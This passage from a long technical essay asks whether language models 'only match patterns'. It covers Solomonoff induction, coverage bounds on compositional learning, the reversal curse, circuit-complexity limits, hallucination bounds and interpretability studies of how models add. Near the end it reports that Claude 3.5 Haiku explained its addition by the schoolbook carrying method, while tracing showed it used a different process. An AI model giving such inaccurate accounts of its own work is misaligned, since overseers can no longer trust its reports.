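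Solomonoff proved that this predictor learns any computable source, meaning any process that a program could simulate, including processes that involve chance. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predictor's probability for the next symbol and the true probability. Over an endless sequence from a source μ, the expected sum of these errors is less than K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 693 plus the constant. Because the sum is finite, the expected errors must shrink toward zero. The treatise concludes that "eventually M will recognize any structure present in a sequence", even one as obscure as every 74th digit of π.

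This predictor only matches patterns, yet with enough data it can learn any computable regularity. So if "pattern" has its broadest sense, premise 2 of the objection (that whatever only matches patterns cannot do X) is false for long addition and for any other task whose correct answers a program could generate. The predictor would still fail on coin flips, which have no regularity, and on sequences that no program can generate, such as a complete list of which programs eventually stop running.

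Nobody can build the predictor, because M is incomputable. It is a sum over infinitely many programs, and a computer can approach its value from below but cannot determine the remaining error. The theorem is therefore about what the word "pattern" rules out, and it doesn't show what actual models can do.

### Models that only approximate it

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that a well-trained model's next-token probabilities come close to Solomonoff's, but its derivation uses the model's own probabilities to estimate program lengths, so some of the agreement follows from that choice. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, based compression on the probabilities of symbols. A compressor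 that tracked only how often digits occur and follow one another would barely shorten the digits of π, although a short program generates them all.

In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) calculate what happens when a model only approximates an ideal predictor. The training data come from many tasks, each with a weight w that reflects how common it is. Suppose the model's average training penalty exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most η bits. If the tasks keep their training proportions, the extra squared error averages no more than about η. In a single task, though, it can be as large as about η/w. With η = 0.01 and a task weight of one in ten million, η/w is 100,000.

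To prove that errors can get this large, Li and Teng construct a predictor that copies the ideal one except after a rare opening, where it guesses at random for the next N symbols. If the opening has probability q, these guesses add at most qN bits to the average penalty, so when q is tiny, N can be very large while the average penalty barely rises. But some task always begins with that opening, and on that task the predictor does no better than chance for N steps.

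This is a worst case, and Li and Teng do not identify an actual model with such a gap. They suggest that their result helps explain why models with high benchmark scores can still do badly in rare situations, and that developers have reason to generate extra training data for important but uncommon tasks. If they are right, a model can have serious weaknesses because of its training mix rather than any limit on pattern matching.

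### A dilemma for the objection

The objection therefore has the same problem with any computable task as it had with ten-digit sums. The narrowest senses of "pattern" imply a strict limit on what models can do, but those senses don't fully describe current models. The broadest sense does describe them, but it rules out only what no program could do.

Chomsky and others have more recently argued almost the reverse of the pattern-matching objection. As Futrell and Mahowald describe the argument, neural networks can approximate anything, so we can learn nothing about language from their success with it. Ptolemy's epicycles, circles moving on circles, could likewise fit any planetary path and so explained none of them. Futrell and Mahowald find this short-sighted. The argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that pattern matching severely limits what models can do, since a system that can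 approximate any pattern should be able to approximate addition.

The dilemma does not rule out resemblance and templates as meanings of "pattern". Either could describe much of what current models do, and both predict errors that researchers can look for, such as a wrong answer after an irrelevant change in content.

Researchers can also test the narrow senses of "pattern". In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) agree that essentially everything they discuss is pattern matching if patterns at any level of abstraction count. They therefore tested whether word statistics and other surface patterns are enough. They described the rules of invented languages to models without giving examples, and chose rules whose correct results would be improbable in ordinary text. They collected 50 answers for each rule in five model setups. At least one model clearly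 followed each rule, and some translations matched the answer key exactly.

These early results cover only some of the project's 14 rules, and the models varied widely. But Zimmerman and colleagues wanted to show only that models can sometimes follow such rules, and even a few exact translations of complicated sentences are good evidence of that.

### Passages rebuilt from nonsense

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas gave a language model nonsense passages that lacked most of the words a narrow pattern matcher could use. The passages, one of which included "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", kept function words such as "the" and "to", word endings and punctuation. One was based on a sports report that ESPN published on the day of the test, so the model could not have trained on it. The model rebuilt it as sports news but got the team names wrong. The numerals were also left in, and they were probably a strong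 clue to the subject.

Another text was a Reddit post asking whether people in the Netherlands eat ontbijtspek, a kind of bacon, raw. The model turned it into a question about whether the flavoring MSG is safe to eat in the United States. When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas gave it the hint "Netherlands", it produced a question about Dutch smoked beef instead of bacon. In this version, a couple bought cold cuts, ate a slice each at home and only then read the label, which roughly matched the original situation. Errors like these make sense if the model is reconstructing the text, because the same grammatical skeleton fits many originals and the model has to fill in a probable one. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas compare this to using context to read a blurred word.

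They presented only a few illustrative cases. To roughly measure success, they used software to turn the original and the reconstruction into embeddings, lists of numbers that reflect a text's content, and compared the two. Identical texts score 1.

A month later, Lupyan and Yang (2026) published the full study, *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, which tested GPT-5.1 on 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction. The model's reconstructions had an average similarity of .59 to the originals, with a range from .34 to .99. As a baseline, the study compared each reconstruction with a random passage of the same genre, which gave an average of .43. The gap shows that the model recovered something specific to each text.

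How much it recovered is less clear. Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that when similarity scores are between about .3 and .7, a reconstruction with the right gist and wrong details can score the same as one with the wrong gist and a few correct details. The average score falls in this range. In one example, more context raised the similarity from .37 to .64, but the reconstruction turned an old mare grazing in a pasture into a young person playing.

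Lupyan and Yang also compared nine passages that were in the training data with nine unpublished student essays on the same topics. The familiar texts averaged .69 and the new ones .61. The difference was not statistically reliable, though with only nine pairs the study could easily have missed a real one. One new essay scored .92. The model turned "Wourge Phrear-gwurr, who sproles into an ghitch flount with his crurp" into a description of a man named Chow who moves into an apartment building with his wife. The model cannot have looked up the essay, but the essay describes a well-known film, *In the Mood for Love*. Nothing in the nonsense indicates the name "Chow", so the model probably drew on what it had learned about the film.

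The only perfect recoveries were of texts from the training data. The best was the opening of *Great Expectations*, where the model restored the family name "Pirrip". Lookup is surely part of the explanation here, but the model still had to find the right passage with almost all of its content words missing, which an ordinary search for matching words could not do.

In another condition, Lupyan and Yang replaced every content word with "BLANK", so the model could no longer see where a word was repeated. Average similarity did not fall, but the results varied more. One legal passage began "In the BLANK BLANK, BLANK BLANK has BLANK over any BLANK BLANK's BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro wrote that in the United States federal law has precedence over any state government's authority. Its version then referred to cigarette packages where the original referred to hearing aids.

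In *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, published in Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio responded to the January paper by arguing that the legal passage kept the structure of a familiar constitutional principle, which was enough to evoke it. More generally, Salvaggio argues that a person's prompt supplies the underlying structure and the model only transforms it. This is a fair account of where much of the information came from. But a model limited to stored sentences or word counts couldn't use that structure once the words were gone, and Salvaggio's argument doesn't imply a limit on what a model can do with the structure it receives.

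The experiments give the clearest evidence against n-gram counts, because the invented strings had no counts to use. They also rule out lookup as a general explanation, because the model recovered much of several texts it had never seen. Resemblance between individual words fails for the same reason as n-gram counts, but resemblance between whole structures could still be part of the explanation, as could templates combined with facts about the world. Training also matters, since models trained only to predict text could not do the task at all, and only reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, did it well. Lupyan and Yang call the ability "highly abstract pattern-matching" and say they have only "the vaguest outlines" of the mechanism. They don't know whether a model first identifies the topic and then fills in the words, or starts with small constructions and infers the topic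 from them.

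## Limits that can be proved

Proving a limit requires an exact description of the system and the task, and often an extra assumption. Terms like "resemblance" and "template" are too loosely defined for a proof. Researchers have proved limits for learners whose data lack the relevant evidence, for models that must answer in too few steps, and for facts that follow no pattern.

### Swapping fragments that behave alike

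Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, give an exact definition of pattern matching, in which a learner notices that two fragments of input have produced the same result in the same context, then swaps one for the other in a new input. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), an earlier and less formal study, Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested transformers, the networks behind current language models, on multi-step problems such as long multiplication. They argued that the models solved these problems by matching pieces of computations from their training data.

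Suppose each input has three tokens: a person, a relation and a detail. To answer, one has to work out whom the relation picks out and then find the detail about that person. In symbols,

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The learner sees inputs and final answers but never the result of f₁. Its training data consist of four examples:

| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ana, mother, birthplace | Lima |
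| Ben, aunt, birthplace | Lima |
| Ana, mother, job | nurse |
| Cal, teacher, age | 52 |

Ana's mother, Ben's aunt and Cal's teacher are the same woman, Maria, but the learner has no record of this. It gets the new input "Ben, aunt, job". The fragments "Ben, aunt" and "Ana, mother" had the same answer when "birthplace" followed them, so the learner replaces the first with the second. This gives "Ana, mother, job", which is in the training data with the answer "nurse".

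The correct answer for "Cal, teacher, job" is also "nurse". But "Cal, teacher" has appeared only before "age", and no other fragment has appeared there, so the learner has no other fragment to substitute for it.

One shared context is weak evidence that two fragments are equivalent, since two different women could both come from Lima. Chang and colleagues therefore call two fragments functionally equivalent only if they have appeared in at least k of the same contexts and the answers always agreed. The coverage of a data set is every input that can be connected to a training example by a chain of swaps between equivalent fragments. "Ben, aunt, job" is within coverage for k = 1, but for k = 2 the data would also need another shared context, such as matching ages for Ana's mother and Ben's aunt.

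A learner that relies only on these swaps cannot reliably answer anything outside its coverage. This follows from the definition, but finding out how far actual models behave like such a learner requires experiments.

### Experiments with random tables

Chang and colleagues trained small models from scratch, using the GPT-2 architecture, on two-step tasks like this one. They filled in the tables for f₁ and f₂ at random so that the models had no other regularity to use. With 50 tokens and 10,000 training examples, the models soon learned test inputs whose fragments had many shared contexts, but took longer to learn those with few. Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about one in 50, however long they trained.

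Nobody could guess an unseen entry in a random table, so the chance result is not evidence of a weakness in transformers. The models also did worse than the evidence allowed, which is more informative. With 5,000 examples, every test input that combined familiar steps was already within coverage for k = 1, but the models needed about 20,000 to get nearly all of those inputs right.

When a model succeeded, fragments with the same hidden result had similar activations at a particular layer and position. In the example, "Ana, mother" and "Ben, aunt" would have nearly the same representation. Chang and colleagues used a form of activation patching to confirm that these clusters of activations affected the answer. So pattern matching in this sense can produce something like a representation of Maria, even though her name never appears in the data.

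They also proved how much data this kind of learning takes. Let n be the number of different tokens. A learner that generalizes within coverage can, with high probability, handle every new combination of familiar steps once the number of random training examples reaches roughly

n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. For k of 2 or more, the learner provably fails on some two-step tasks if it has less data.

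In the experiments, the base model had an exponent of 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens multiplied the data requirement by about 4.8, while the number of possible inputs grew eightfold. The exponents for models with 68 million, 96 million and 1.5 billion parameters (weights) were 2.13, 2.26 and 2.28, so the data requirement grew about as fast for a model more than twenty times larger.

The close match with 2.25 is partly luck. Chang and colleagues located each data requirement only to within about 25 percent, and they varied the number of tokens only from 50 to 200, so an exponent could be off by as much as 0.2. On a related task with two steps in parallel, the exponent fell from 2.47 in the smallest model to 2.17 in the largest, a drop not much larger than this possible error. The experiments support the claim that model size does not help much, but they do not rule out a modest effect.

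### When one token matters twice

Suppose the third token stands for the question of what the person calls the woman. Ana calls Maria "Mom" and Ben calls her "Auntie". The relation now both picks out Maria and directly affects the answer. Swapping "Ben, aunt" for "Ana, mother" gives the wrong answer, although both fragments pick out the same woman. The learner can safely swap only fragments that share a relation, such as "Ana, mother" and "Dan, mother" if Dan is Ana's brother. This splits the evidence into many small groups.

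Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. Their models failed to generalize fully on such tasks even when the training data included most of the possible combinations, and increasing model size to 1.5 billion parameters made no significant difference. One model reached 96 percent after 36,000 passes through the data, but it had formed separate representations for each value of the token with two roles and never a single one for the hidden result. This suggests that path ambiguity greatly increases the training needed to generalize but does not make generalization impossible.

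Chain of thought reduces the training data needed for tasks with many steps. Chang and colleagues trained models to write the hidden result before the answer (in the example, "Maria" and then "nurse"). On three-step tasks the exponent dropped from 2.58 to 1.76, and tasks with two, three and five steps then had nearly the same exponent, because each step had become a small task of its own. Path ambiguity became less severe but persisted, perhaps because the data still never showed that "Maria" should mean the same thing after "mother" as after "aunt".

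### Generalization beyond coverage

The coverage bound doesn't apply to some kinds of generalization. A learner may pick up a property of a function. If it learns that order doesn't matter in addition, for example, it can work out 5 + 3 from 3 + 5 without having seen the two in any shared context. A learner may also reuse one operation in several places. The rule for carrying is the same in every column of a sum, so practice on the tens column can help with the thousands. Chang and colleagues used random tables to remove these regularities, and they accept that current language models seem to go far beyond what pattern matching alone can do.

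The theorem is therefore about one way of using evidence. It still holds if a model answers correctly outside its coverage, but the model must have used something else to do so. The bound applies most directly to arbitrary associations, which have no rule to discover. It also plausibly explains why models do badly on rare combinations of familiar things, since those have few shared contexts.

### The reversal curse

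In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" failed to learn "B is A", and named this the reversal curse. A model that has learned that Ana's mother is Maria may be unable to name Maria's daughter.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a statement is not always a fair test of the reversal curse. "Maria is the mother of Ana" reverses to "Ana is a child of Maria", so the relation has to change too. And "Rex is a dog" does not imply that any given dog is Rex. The curse is a failure to answer a reversed question whose answer follows from the original fact.

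Chang and colleagues attribute the reversal failure to missing coverage, since training on "A is B" never shows a model what follows "B is". This explanation would apply to many other failures, and *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) offers a more specific one. Its controlled experiments with artificial facts traced the failure mainly to left-to-right prediction rather than to an inability to handle inverse relations. When the training data presented facts in both orders, accuracy in the two directions became nearly identical.

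The two explanations fit together, because text in both orders is the evidence that coverage requires. Masked diffusion models, which fill in missing words in any order, are also less prone to the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy that keeps the usual left-to-right prediction. The curse results from training on only one order, and developers can reduce it by changing the data or the training method.

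### Answering in a single pass

A model may have all the evidence it needs but too few steps to use it. A transformer has the same number of layers whether its input is ten tokens long or ten thousand. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) used this fact to show that a transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰.

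The class TC⁰ comes from the theory of Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that output 0 or 1. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a constant depth and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. A gate can take any number of inputs. Some are majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1, so these circuits can count.

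The argument goes through a transformer operation by operation. Each layer multiplies numbers, adds up lists of them and computes attention weights. If the length of the numbers in bits grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a constant-depth circuit can do each of these operations. Stacking a hundred layers multiplies the depth by a hundred, but the depth is still constant, so a longer input makes the circuit wider without making it deeper.

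It's hard to escape this bound by building the model differently. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to models that compute with far more precise numbers than any practical model uses. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a model with fixed depth would probably need a width that grows faster than any polynomial to escape it, which is infeasible.

TC⁰ still includes substantial computations, however, such as multiplying two numbers of any length, which is one of the critics' favorite examples. This bound therefore cannot explain a model's mistakes when it multiplies in a single pass.

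### Shuffling five cups

Imagine five cups in a row and a list of n shuffles, each of which rearranges all five. The task is to give the final order. Applying the shuffles one at a time takes n steps. A quicker method combines neighboring shuffles in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand shuffles take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly with n, and nobody knows a method that keeps it constant.

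NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and depth grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-cup problem is NC¹-complete, meaning that a constant-depth method for it would yield one for every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) calls it a "widely believed conjecture" that they differ. If they do, no transformer can solve the five-cup problem in one pass for lists of every length, however it is trained.

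A constant-depth method exists for four cups. The rearrangements of four things form a solvable group, and *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) explains that shallow circuits can handle all such groups. So the limit depends on a specific feature of the task, and a long list alone does not produce it.

*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) compares the cup problem to interpreting phrases like "the child of the enemy of Ann". Each "the … of" roughly rearranges the people the phrase could refer to. Keeping track of a person through a long story with many changes of role is a similar task, though few stories contain enough changes to be difficult for a model with many layers.

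### Writing the steps down

The limit applies only if the model has to answer immediately. If it can write down the order of the cups after each shuffle, each new pass has to handle only one shuffle. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer with T written steps can simulate any circuit with T gates, even if the circuit is far too deep for one pass. With a chain of thought, a transformer with only one or two layers can solve the cup problem for any number of shuffles.

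The chain has to grow fast enough with the problem, though. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Letting the number of layers grow at that rate is probably enough to get beyond TC⁰. A model can do this by running the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, more times for longer inputs.

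*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a trained model loses its chain of written intermediate results. The main task used lists of rearrangements, drawn from the 60 rearrangements of five things that an even number of swaps can produce. Small transformers that wrote out every intermediate result solved lists of all the lengths tested, up to 128. Erasing the finished chain before the model answered reduced accuracy to chance, which is one in 60. Models that had never learned to write a chain did well on short lists but failed on longer ones, and those with more layers could handle longer lists before failing.

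Erasing the chains of thought of open reasoning models on competition mathematics lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences in a chain did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. These results show that the models use what they write. They are weaker evidence of a limit on what models can do in a single pass, because nobody knows the best accuracy a single pass could reach on such problems, and these models were trained to answer with a chain.

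### The assumption nobody has proved

The conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ is unproved. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) states that its limit on models without a chain of thought depends on this conjecture. The finding that one pass can do no better than chance on He and colleagues' main task must also rest on an unproved assumption, since proving it without one would prove the conjecture.

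*Let Me Think!* (2025) uses a slightly safer assumption for a different task, deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. It assumes that TC⁰ does not contain every problem a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory. Those problems include all of NC¹, so the assumption would be true if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and could be true even if they don't.

Assumptions of this kind look less secure than they did. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Many proofs of difficulty relied on the hypothesis and have now lost their premise, but the refutation makes no practical problem easier. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is no better than checking every possibility until the input has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses,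 far more than any computer could store.

The same could happen to the five-cup limit, though there is no sign of it yet. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science up to October 7, and none of them settles whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses two big results from November, a proof that certain algebraic formulas are hard to compute and a faster method for finding minimum spanning trees, but neither settles the question. If someone proved the two classes equal, a shallow circuit for five cups would exist, but a model would still have to learn it. The experiments by He and colleagues would stand, because their small models failed on long lists whether or not the conjecture is true.

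### Birthdays and other arbitrary facts

Some questions have answers that follow no rule, and more layers or more written steps would not help a model answer them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper explains such errors with a lower bound on the error rate, extending an earlier bound from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

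The bound depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. Suppose the data contain 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Any of the 1,000 could equally have come last, and only those 200 would have given a new birthday if they had. So about 20 percent of further statements should also be about people whose birthdays are missing from the data. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

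A model that imitates its training text well will state birthdays for people like these about as often as the text does. It has no way to know the dates, and 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong. So it should make errors on at least about 20 percent of birthday questions. In the full version, s is the share of facts that appear once, N is the number of training examples and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, with at least 99 percent probability,

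error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With s = 0.2 and N = 100 million, the bound is about 0.18 − δ. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm whose error rate is close to s, so the bound could not be much higher.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, as when it rains on 30 percent of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance. Here, δ measures departure from a weak version of calibration, in which answers above a certain probability make up the same share of the model's output as of the training text. Next-token training pushes δ toward zero, because if the shares differed, scaling those answers' probabilities up or down would lower the training penalty.

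The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, which favors the model, and it does not depend on transformers or on predicting one word at a time. But it does require the facts to be arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors on facts that follow from a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523, or on facts that appear many times in the training data. They put most published articles in the second group, so the theorem does not explain why models invent references. It also doesn't cover a fact that a model states correctly in one language but gets wrong in another, since that fact was in the training data.

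### The option of saying "I don't know"

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. It imitates its training text very poorly, so its δ is large and the bound permits an error rate of zero. A more useful program with a database and a calculator could answer what it can and decline everything else. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models with no training beyond predicting text.

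Later training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for declining, so guessing can only raise the score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini declined far more often and made many fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

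They propose that each question should state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, a model that is right with probability p expects p − 3(1 − p) points from answering. That is positive only when p is above 0.75. They also tried a simple safeguard on four frontier models, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. This reduced errors but also correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

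Declining to answer prevents the error but does not supply the birthday. A search tool can find the date if someone has published it. Otherwise, no system can answer the question, and neither can a person who has never heard the date. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives such unanswerable questions as the reason accuracy will never reach 100 percent.

### What the phrase leaves out

None of these limits can be derived just from the claim that a system "only matches patterns". A transformer that fails on a long list of shuffles when it has to answer at once can succeed if it writes out the order of the cups after each shuffle. The claim describes the transformer equally well in both cases, so it can't explain why only one of them fails. The explanation depends on the number of steps and on a conjecture about circuits that doesn't involve statistics or text.

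The training examples can also change while the learner stays the same. Adding the line "Cal, teacher, birthplace: Lima" to the four examples brings the job of Cal's teacher within coverage for k = 1. So a critic who blames missing coverage for a failure, such as a wrong answer to an altered puzzle, can say which examples should fix it, and others can test that claim by adding them.

A language model fails to predict unpublished birthdays because there is no pattern to match. Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which can learn any computable regularity, would also have to guess. So would a reasoner that nobody would call a pattern matcher, which means "only pattern matching" does not explain the model's failure.

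## Stored answers, rules of thumb and general procedures inside models

A proof can rule out some ways of reaching an answer, but researchers have to examine a trained model to find out which way it uses. Arithmetic is a good place to start because they can check every answer and choose sums the model has never seen.

Suppose a model has trained on 3,000 of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100. If it has memorized the answers, it will get those 3,000 right and do little better than guessing on the rest. If it has a general procedure, it will get nearly all the others right too, and any errors will come from a step that went wrong, such as a dropped carry. A model could also combine many rules of thumb that each narrow down the answer, such as that two odd numbers have an even sum, or that something near 40 plus something near 60 is near 100. Enough overlapping rules can single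 out one number, so this model would get many unseen sums right but fail on groups of sums where its rules are weak. All three methods could be called pattern matching, but only the memorizing model is looking up stored answers.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out almost completely how one small network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition of numbers from 0 to 112, in which sums start again from zero after 112, as hours do on a clock. They trained the network on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

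The network treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, so five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

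For 9 and 5, the cosines are 0 and −0.87, and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is the point at 60 degrees.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. On the clock, the right answer, 2, scores 1, and its neighbors, 1 and 3, each score 0.87. With 113 numbers, the neighbors would score 0.998, so the right answer would barely stand out. The network widens the gap by using several circles, with a different angle between consecutive numbers on each. If each hour is 150 degrees on a second clock, the neighbors score −0.87 there, which cancels their score on the first clock. The right answer now has a total of 2, and no other hour has more than 1. Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five circles.

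Ablations confirmed this. Removing the five circles' contribution from the output reduced the network to guessing, while removing everything else slightly improved its predictions. This is much better evidence of a general procedure than a high test score, because it identifies the steps and shows that the network depends on them.

### From memorizing to generalizing

The network developed this procedure during training. Early on, it got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

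Nanda and colleagues found that the change was more gradual than it looked. They took the network at different stages of training, removed the five circles and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, removing the circles made little difference because the network was relying on memorized answers. Over the next 8,000 passes, removing them did increasing damage, even though the intact network's scores hardly changed. During this period, the network was switching from stored answers to a procedure on questions it already got right.

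The cause was probably weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. The circle method needs smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay favors it and eventually removes the memorized answers. The networks never generalized without weight decay or something similar, but they generalized without a delay when they had enough training data. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes the process as a competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits, which are groups of parts that work together.

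So the same network, trained on the same examples for the same objective, can memorize at one stage and follow a procedure at another. This supports Millière and Buckner's warning about judging a model by its design and training data. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same task. But trigonometric addition isn't limited to one network design. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found both grokking and the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates images.

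### Addition in language models

A network that has seen only 113 numbers and no text may be a poor guide to language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the circle method in three language models with six to eight billion weights. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98 percent.

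These models represent numbers in a shape resembling a helix, or spiral staircase. One part of the representation grows steadily with the number, and the rest places the number on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle for 10, 36 and 46 share a point because both end in 6. Adding 59 to 36 moves the position on this circle to the point for numbers ending in 5. The circle for 100 identifies the last two digits as 95, and the steady part distinguishes 95 from 195.

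Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this with activation patching. They ran a model on one sum and replaced the activations for its first number with values calculated from the helix formula for a different number. At best, this raised the score of the new correct answer 86 percent as much as copying in the different number's real activations did. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together at the equals sign. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

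The researchers could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, but they suppose that it uses the trigonometric identities. They also accept that the models may use other methods. That seems likely for GPT-J, which gets almost a fifth of these small sums wrong, though a sound procedure working with noisy numbers could also make mistakes.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama3 models and concluded instead that the models add and subtract with a "bag of heuristics". In their main example, 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B (a single unit in a feed-forward network) becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties, such as whether the first number is even. Together they give 158 the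 highest score, though no single neuron has to identify it.

About 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each middle and late layer were enough for most of the model's performance. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on problems where it applied fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 percent, and it fell less on other problems. Llama3-8B's errors also looked like those of a bundle of heuristics. On the problems it got wrong, it had enough relevant neurons, but they contributed slightly too little to the right answer.

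Pythia also showed no sign of the switch that Nanda and colleagues saw. Heuristics were already its main mechanism at the earliest stage of training at which it did arithmetic well, and they developed gradually from there. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the models they studied receive a number such as 226 as a single token. Column addition requires separate digits, so a model that reads one digit at a time might well use a different method.

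The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 8 is a heuristic in one account, while in the other it responds to a position on the circle for 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the most influential neurons in GPT-J follow repeating patterns like this. The remaining disagreement is about whether these parts together form a procedure that would work on new numbers. Neither study can settle that, because both used only numbers that fit in one token.

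### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model, adds 36 and 59, and published the results in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They worked with features, which are recurring patterns of activation that they extract from a model and label by what triggers them. Claude uses two paths at once. One estimates the size of the answer as "near 92". The other works out the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which leads to "ends in 5". Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

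The last-digit path uses lookup, since Claude has memorized the addition table for single digits, as most people have. But Claude looks up only the last digit and combines it with an estimate of the sum, so it doesn't need to have stored the whole answer.

Claude also uses the fragment outside arithmetic problems. The same 6-and-9 feature is active when Claude predicts the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Claude can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In (4 + 5) × 3, it computes 9 and uses it in the multiplication instead of outputting it. The researchers don't know how Claude recognizes that a citation calls for addition, and their method captures only part of what happens in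 the model.

They then asked Claude how it had got 95. It described the schoolbook method, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the tracing showed the same two paths as before. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and learned to add through a separate process. Unlike a chain of thought, this explanation came after the answer, so it is poor evidence that Claude uses a carrying procedure. Nor would a wrong explanation be good evidence that it can't add.

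### The board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers have asked a similar question about whether networks build models of the world. A network that predicts a game's moves might rely on which moves tend to follow others, or it might keep track of the board.

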